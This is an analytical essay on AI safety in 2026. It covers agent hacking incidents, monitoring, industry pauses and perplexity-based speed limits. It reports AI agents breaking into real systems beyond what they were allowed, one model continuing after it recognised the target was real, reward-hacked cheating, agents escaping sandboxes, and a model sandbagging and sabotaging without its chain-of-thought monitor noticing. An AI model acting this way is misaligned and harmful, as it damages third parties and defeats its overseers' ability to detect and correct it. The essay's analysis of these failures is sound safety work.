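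OpenAI had a chance to prevent the breach. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admitted that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after agents crashed an internal service, security staff opened an investigation, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and let testing resume. The leaders of that response didn't understand what the message board was or why it mattered. The attack began within a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or ignored several signs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to it.

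Anthropic's agents had internet access by mistake. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no connection, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so they mostly took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. The company considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for most of what happened, but the oldest model involved, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that the target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The earliest incident was in April, so it went undetected for about three months.

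AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that companies use to block hacking. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a real person into accepting malicious code, but the person refused. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being alert. It also cautions that the agents may sometimes have believed they were in a fictional scenario.

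The accident rates look very different, at about 1 run in 23,500 for Anthropic and 1 in 12 for AISI. But AISI's test was very hard, some of its instructions wrongly implied that agents couldn't succeed within the rules, and every agent could use the internet. Neither figure measures how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where filters and monitoring would stop some misbehavior. The figures are more useful for comparing models within the same test. In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and five other models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is too big to be luck alone.

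### A model that is harder to monitor

Developers have one unusually good way to catch misbehaviour. Today's strongest models write out much of their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they act, and a second AI can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic caught its cheating researchers this way, and OpenAI used chains of thought to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

The method works less well on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to write anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately perform badly, and carry out some acts of sabotage, without the monitor detecting it. OpenAI calls the decline "substantial" in the model card, the technical document it published with Astra, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled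 for its new Astra model* reported.

OpenAI stresses that it mostly found these problems by instructing Astra to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol when nobody tells it to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. Some of that drop could come from monitors missing more, rather than from better behaviour. If they caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if Astra behaved no better. The real difference in detection is probably smaller, since monitors can read a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and Astra also did better in other OpenAI tests.

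Part of the decline may come from a design choice. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a more efficient process in which some of the reasoning never appears as words. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki and several colleagues had put their names to a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile". Even with the old design, a more capable model might be harder to monitor because it is better at choosing what to write.

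*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post that examines OpenAI's tests, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop serving its current purpose within a year. That is only a forecast, but this monitoring is the companies' best tool for catching misbehaviour, and it has become less effective as their models have improved. This is a problem for the theory of learning by building, which requires that safety methods developed on one model still work on the next.

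### What rivals copied

Anthropic argues that its safety practices spread to its competitors, but in the clearest case of one company prompting another, a competitor prompted Anthropic. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says this disclosure led it to begin searching its own records for something similar two days later. Without the disclosure, Anthropic's three breaches might have stayed hidden much longer.

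All three organisations then asked METR for an independent review. This is less clearly imitation, because they had similar accidents within weeks of each other and METR was an obvious choice. Each might have done the same without the others' example.

There is good evidence that embedded evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI. Altman promised in September to match Amodei's commitment, and by November Mowshowitz's *AI #195* referred to OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". The word "somewhat" suggests that OpenAI copied only part of the idea. OpenAI also had its own reasons to welcome outsiders after the events of that summer.

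The usual example of the race to the top is weaker evidence. After Anthropic published a policy on dangerous capabilities in 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published their own. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and fifteen other companies promised governments that they would publish such policies before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its policy that month, when the promise was due, though Anthropic may have given governments the idea.

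Bad practices spread too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their models. Proving that imitation caused these retreats is no easier than proving that it caused the improvements. But anyone who credits Anthropic with its rivals' safety policies should also ask whether its decision in February to drop its promise to pause made it easier for them to weaken theirs.

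### The grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded nine companies in July 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. Meta was fourth, up from sixth. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01.

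Seven independent experts awarded the grades, according to *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). They judged each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic led in five, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it uses a broader set of tests and works with more outside testers. The experts rely on public documents and what the companies tell them. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of eight companies answered the institute's survey for the previous edition, from December 2025, and that no company got better than a D for existential safety.

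The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has no reason to flatter the companies. Its ranking of them deserves more trust than its low grades, because a general bias against AI companies would lower every grade without changing the order.

The index measures how carefully a company behaves, and a careful company can still make a dangerous product. Anthropic had the highest grade, but its Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test later that month. A company with an F whose models are too weak to break into anything may pose less danger today than a company with a C+ whose models can. The grades are fair evidence for Anthropic's claim that it takes more care than its rivals, but they don't show whether that care is keeping up with the dangers of its models.

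### Warnings, or dangers of the companies' own making

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". People who think AI this capable was coming anyway can take considerable comfort from what followed. Nobody seems to have suffered lasting harm. OpenAI afterwards isolated its agents more strictly, used much more computing power to monitor them, and began requiring new models to pass an alignment test before staff can use them. Several companies also paused some of their work.

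Researchers probably did need strong agents to learn some of the lessons. OpenAI found that agents meant to work alone had started to cooperate and adopt each other's goals. It also found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. AISI independently suspected that nearly impossible tasks had pushed its agents towards breaking the rules. Researchers would have learned much less about this from weak agents, which fail at such tasks without finding a way to cheat.

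Other lessons were basic. AISI resolved to restrict internet access, watch tests as they happen, and check that agents can solve a task in the intended way, and Anthropic's list was much the same. Security engineers could have written these lists years earlier, and AISI admits that it didn't reconsider its earlier judgment about internet access quickly enough as models improved. An accident that reminds people to take precautions they already knew about has some value, but it doesn't teach them anything new that would justify building the AI that caused it.

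The critics' strongest argument is that OpenAI helped create the danger it later learned from. OpenAI acknowledges that agents in one of its training runs tried elaborate forms of cheating more and more often, that the training reinforced this behaviour, and that this may have contributed to the attack. The company also ran the model with reduced safeguards and overlooked the early signs. On this view, the lessons it learned afterwards don't count in favour of having built the model.

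OpenAI's best answer is that other developers, including those who let anyone download their models, will soon have agents just as capable. If a less careful company would have built such agents a year later, OpenAI's accident gave everyone a year's warning. That warning is worth far less if nobody would have built them for ten years without OpenAI and Anthropic pushing the field forward, because the two companies would then have created most of the danger themselves. The two sides judge the same events in July differently because they make different assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

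The value of the warning also depends on whether more will follow. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, considers the attack a major warning shot but wrote that it "might be the last one we get". That is plausible because the investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to understand this attack, and Astra already writes down less of its reasoning.

### Evidence without a second history

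Nobody can observe how safe AI would be today if the last ten years had passed without OpenAI and Anthropic. No unaffected group of companies exists for comparison either, because every other developer has learned from their products, hired their staff or hurried to catch up with them. Accident counts are also unreliable. Anthropic found its breaches only when it looked for them, so a rise in reported accidents could reflect worse behaviour or better searching.

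The nearest substitute is to compare developers with each other. If careful companies make safer models, outside tests should show it. In December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan published the rates at which models cheated in 25 scenarios, as iAfrica reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The table shows some of these rates alongside the grades from July.

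| Company | Index grade | Model tested | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, which is decent evidence that who builds a model affects how it behaves. It also suggests that not every company has adopted whatever these two do to prevent cheating. But Google DeepMind has the same grade as OpenAI and did worse than xAI. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line, so this partly compares a flagship with a budget model. Google's strongest models came first in a different test, which measured whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an agent. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and against an open model from Nvidia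 94.3% of the time.

Successive models from one company provide a second kind of evidence. Of the three Claude models that broke into real systems, only the most recent stopped once it recognised that they were real. Anthropic says this is consistent with models improving, and rightly adds that three isolated incidents can't establish it. Astra's better results on OpenAI's alignment tests also suggest improvement, though they are subject to the doubt about monitoring. This evidence can show that a company is learning, but not that it is learning fast enough. A model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but can do ten times the damage is more dangerous overall.

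It would also help to know where the most useful safety research comes from. A historian could list the safety methods that developers now rely on and record whether inventing each one required training a frontier model, only paid access to one, or neither. Anthropic's August study would mostly fall in the second group. If nearly all the other methods did too, a few companies could build strong models slowly and let outside researchers study them, and safety research would lose little.

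AISI's accident suggests a cheaper experiment. AISI ran seven models through the same kind of challenge, and two broke the rules. Repeating a properly contained version with every new model, from every company, would show whether agents behave better as they become more capable. The companies would also have to give AISI their unreleased models, since an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

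## Whether a slowdown could hold and what it would buy

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had twice paused work on its strongest models, and Anthropic had delayed training its next one. Each company chose for itself when to stop and start again. Their experience gives some idea of how long a company will keep to a slowdown and what it can get done during one.

### The pauses of 2026

| Company | Trigger | What it stopped | How long | What continued |
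|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security tests with AI agents |
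| OpenAI, 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later | Work on other models |
| Anthropic, November | No particular incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and updates to existing models |

Reinforcement learning is a training stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results. OpenAI had reason to stop this stage in particular because, before the Hugging Face attack, it had rewarded some agents for cheating.

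OpenAI's August pause was much narrower than the complete stop suggested by the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the attack the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work one job at a time. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI later said it had restarted the large run on 28 August, and it released GPT-6 Astra six days after the restart.

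The monitoring OpenAI introduced may matter more than the two weeks, because it continues. If an automated monitor reports that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

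OpenAI resumed work on 1 October after its September pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's announcements could have thought its strongest models were still idle.

OpenAI used those 11 days to improve its security. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways to escape their sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they weren't supposed to contact. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and barred internet access. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that other companies also use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

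The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to assess. OpenAI halted the rollout because it needed to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. It is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

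OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 and released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. Astra's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests is some evidence that the company fixed the behaviour that worried its researchers. If it did, it acted as a careful developer should. But withholding GPT-6.1 did little to slow the advance in capability.

Anthropic's delay is different because no accident forced it. Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with safety progress by January, WPXI reported. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models but kept updating its top-of-the-line Mythos and Fable models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

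Google doesn't appear to have announced a comparable pause. In September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, KTVU reported. By early December it was selling access to a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. Meta had delayed its Muse model after Muse broke into another company during testing.

### What a delay is worth

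Recent estimates suggest that AI's time horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, a delay of $d$ months would make the horizon on any later date shorter by a factor of $2^{d/4}$. The last column of this table is for a future date on which the best model would have a 40-hour horizon without any delay.

| Delay | Growth in the time horizon | Horizon on that date with the delay |
|---|---|---|
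| 11 days (OpenAI's September pause) | 6% | 38 hours |
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait) | 8% | 37 hours |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 27% | 31 hours |
| 60 days (Amodei's proposed minimum) | 41% | 28 hours |
| 90 days (Amodei's proposed maximum, unless extended) | 67% | 24 hours |
| One year | 8 times | 5 hours |
| Two years | 64 times | 38 minutes |

As Amodei says, a six-week delay is substantial for a company whose rivals are a month or two behind. For everyone else, a model that can do 31-hour tasks is probably about as dangerous as one that can do 40-hour tasks. The one-year and two-year delays would matter more because they would postpone abilities that today's models don't have.

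The answer also depends on the doubling time. A six-week delay would postpone growth of 16% if horizons doubled every 196 days, compared with 39% if they doubled every 89 days. Faster progress therefore makes each week of delay more useful, but it also means a company gives up more by waiting.

All these figures assume that progress stops completely during the delay, which hasn't happened. If half of Anthropic's progress comes from research that is continuing as usual, its six-week delay holds the company back by three weeks, or about 13%, and possibly less. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of its progress came from later stages of training, so a pause in pretraining would have slowed it very little. Pretraining has improved quickly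 again since then, which makes Anthropic's delay more meaningful. OpenAI's pauses mainly covered reinforcement learning, so its pretraining may have continued.

The 14-day wait saves even less, because Anthropic's staff can go on using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one. Over 14 days, working with the old model loses

$$14 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.2}\right) \approx 2.3 \text{ days}$$

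of progress. By the same calculation, a 60-day wait would lose 10 days and a 90-day wait 15. But if each new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would lose a full week and the 90-day wait about six weeks. This is a sensible feature of the rule, since it costs little while people still do most of the research and much more as AI takes over. Unlike a single delay, the wait also applies again to every model that advances the frontier.

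Competition reduces the saving further. If Anthropic leads by one month and delays its next model by six weeks, a rival catches up after a month, so the world's most capable model arrives at most a month late. If all the American companies stopped, their lead over China would limit the delay. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, they could postpone 2.8- to 8-fold growth before Chinese companies caught up. Catching up could take longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, or less time if they steal one. Delaying the frontier by two years would almost certainly require China's cooperation.

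### Using the time

A delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time to work on safety. A hundred of the people Anthropic was moving to safety work could do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks, and 100 person-years if they stay for a year. The transfers may therefore help more than the delay, and they also slow capability research by taking people away from it.

Much of this work is on security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters to prevent theft of its models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and begun to replace outside software with its own. This work could preserve the lead that makes a later slowdown possible, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's models have the goals their developers intend.

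The company is also working on alignment. It is improving its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data, and before adopting a major new algorithm, it checks whether the algorithm would make a model harder to monitor. That check could prevent the kind of decline OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, but a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

AI might help researchers get more out of a short delay. In six weeks, five AI agents working at the rate of Anthropic's August study could test more than 3,000 ideas for fixing one kind of misbehaviour. But research that no test can score may still take years, so a six-week delay won't help it much.

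### Perplexity as a speed limit

If companies agree to limit capability, they need a way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and published OpenAI's scores.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

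$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

OpenAI reports $L$, the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of one half, one quarter and one eighth, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as unsure as someone guessing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

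OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of company code kept out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the scores fell. The middle column below converts each score $L$ into $e^{-L}$, a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

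| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown; Pachocki expects more major abilities |

An improvement from 37% to 47% can reflect such a difference in ability because small improvements multiply with each token. A model that scores 0.76 gives a 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher than one that scores 0.99.

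Pachocki wants companies to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will pass until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on a second limit, and so on. Developers can usually forecast a large model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so an inspector could object before the large run begins. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss, as a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus pointed out in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes.

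However, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki admits this, and adds that OpenAI may not even be testing for whatever appears next. A limit of 0.70 might therefore be far too strict or far too loose. He also acknowledges several other problems, which kv.by's *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ* summarises:

- Companies train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
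- Perplexity doesn't measure practical ability.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining. A model that learns to reason at length can solve much harder problems without predicting text any better.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible on real data.

The omission of later training is the most serious of these. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, yet GPT-5.2 is far more capable. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of the next three years' progress. This is a good reason for OpenAI to propose using perplexity alongside other tests.

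A model's score also depends on how it divides text into tokens. If one company's system cuts the same text into 20% fewer tokens, a log-perplexity of 0.76 becomes 0.95, even though the model predicts the text just as well. An inspector can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI used only a small sample.

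A speed limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat on tests, because companies would want their models to score worse rather than better. For example, a company could leave most programming code out of a model's pretraining so that it scores badly on an inspector's sample of code, then teach it to program afterwards. The inspector would therefore have to see how the company trained the model, as well as the model's score.

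OpenAI's figures are still valuable, and it gave up some commercial secrecy to publish them. No other frontier company has released comparable figures. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic prefers capability tests but hasn't named a specific alternative.

### What evaluators have been able to see

OpenAI complained in November that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Embedded evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals were slowing down too.

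Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. METR had already seen internal data and interviewed staff for its study of the company's research. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

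These evaluators had enough access to find serious problems, which is much more useful than only being able to read a company's own safety report. But an employee who found such a problem could go back a week later to check the fix. Mowshowitz thinks both companies have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, mainly because they have trade secrets to protect, and giving outsiders access without exposing those secrets is expensive and annoying.

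Evaluators may be able to confirm a pause in pretraining without seeing many company secrets. A large run ties up tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and a data centre's records would show it. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the chips spend much of their time running the model on tasks, as they do when they serve customers. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need to know what the model was working on and whether anyone was using the results to retrain it. Judging whether a model is safe enough to end the pause requires the most access.

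### Agreements without penalties

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Altman wants to build on its promise of common safety standards by discussing perplexity.

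None of these terms limits how fast a company may improve its models. An outside auditor could check that a company follows its rules, but the company would still write them. The accord probably helps most by giving rivals an official reason to discuss standards with one another.

They need to be careful in those discussions, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition. Anthropic can delay a model on its own, but if it and OpenAI agree to delay their models together, they may be acting like a cartel whose members agree to produce less. Their concern for safety might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures.

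Under antitrust law, an agreement on how to test models would be fairly safe, but an agreement not to go below a certain perplexity would be much riskier. The President's support wouldn't remove the risk, because customers can sue as well as the government can. Congress could exempt such agreements. It could also set the limit itself, so the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

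By the end of November, Congress was not close to doing either. Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of possible legislation. Sanders had introduced his ban, but it had little chance of passing. Lotz reported that states had led on AI regulation so far, that Congress was arguing over whether to override them, and that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. According to Mowshowitz, the three bills Amodei supports by name are MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They are meant to restrain China, so they could lengthen the American lead without requiring any American company to use the extra time for safety.

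After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called these talks simply an AI dialogue. The reporting channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't let either country see what the other is training, so it can't support an agreement to slow down.

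### Technical and political obstacles

Pausing the largest training runs for a few months is mostly a political problem. OpenAI has shown that a frontier company can stop and restart its work. Inspectors could check a pause in pretraining with records that already exist, and only a handful of companies would have to take part. A pause still needs a law or an antitrust exemption, and enough trust that nobody will use it to get ahead. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that the company will find it very difficult to get every frontier developer to agree.

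Governments also have to choose whether to regulate at home or reach an international agreement first. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach an agreement before either seriously regulates its own companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group suggests it may be better to start at home. American companies have enough of a lead for a short slowdown, and American inspectors would learn how to check a slowdown before they had to check China's.

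A limit that lasts for years faces technical problems that no law can solve. Better training methods would let developers do more with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch more and more companies. Nobody has a measure of capability that covers both pretraining and everything after it. Pachocki's milestone also requires someone to invent a better way to monitor AI. If companies agree not to pass a certain score until they have one, and nobody finds it, they will have to choose between stopping indefinitely and breaking the agreement. The longer they wait, the more money they lose and the more tempting it becomes to declare an inadequate method good enough.

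Anthropic will face a small version of that choice in January, when it must decide whether its safeguards justify starting the next training run. No regulator will check its decision.
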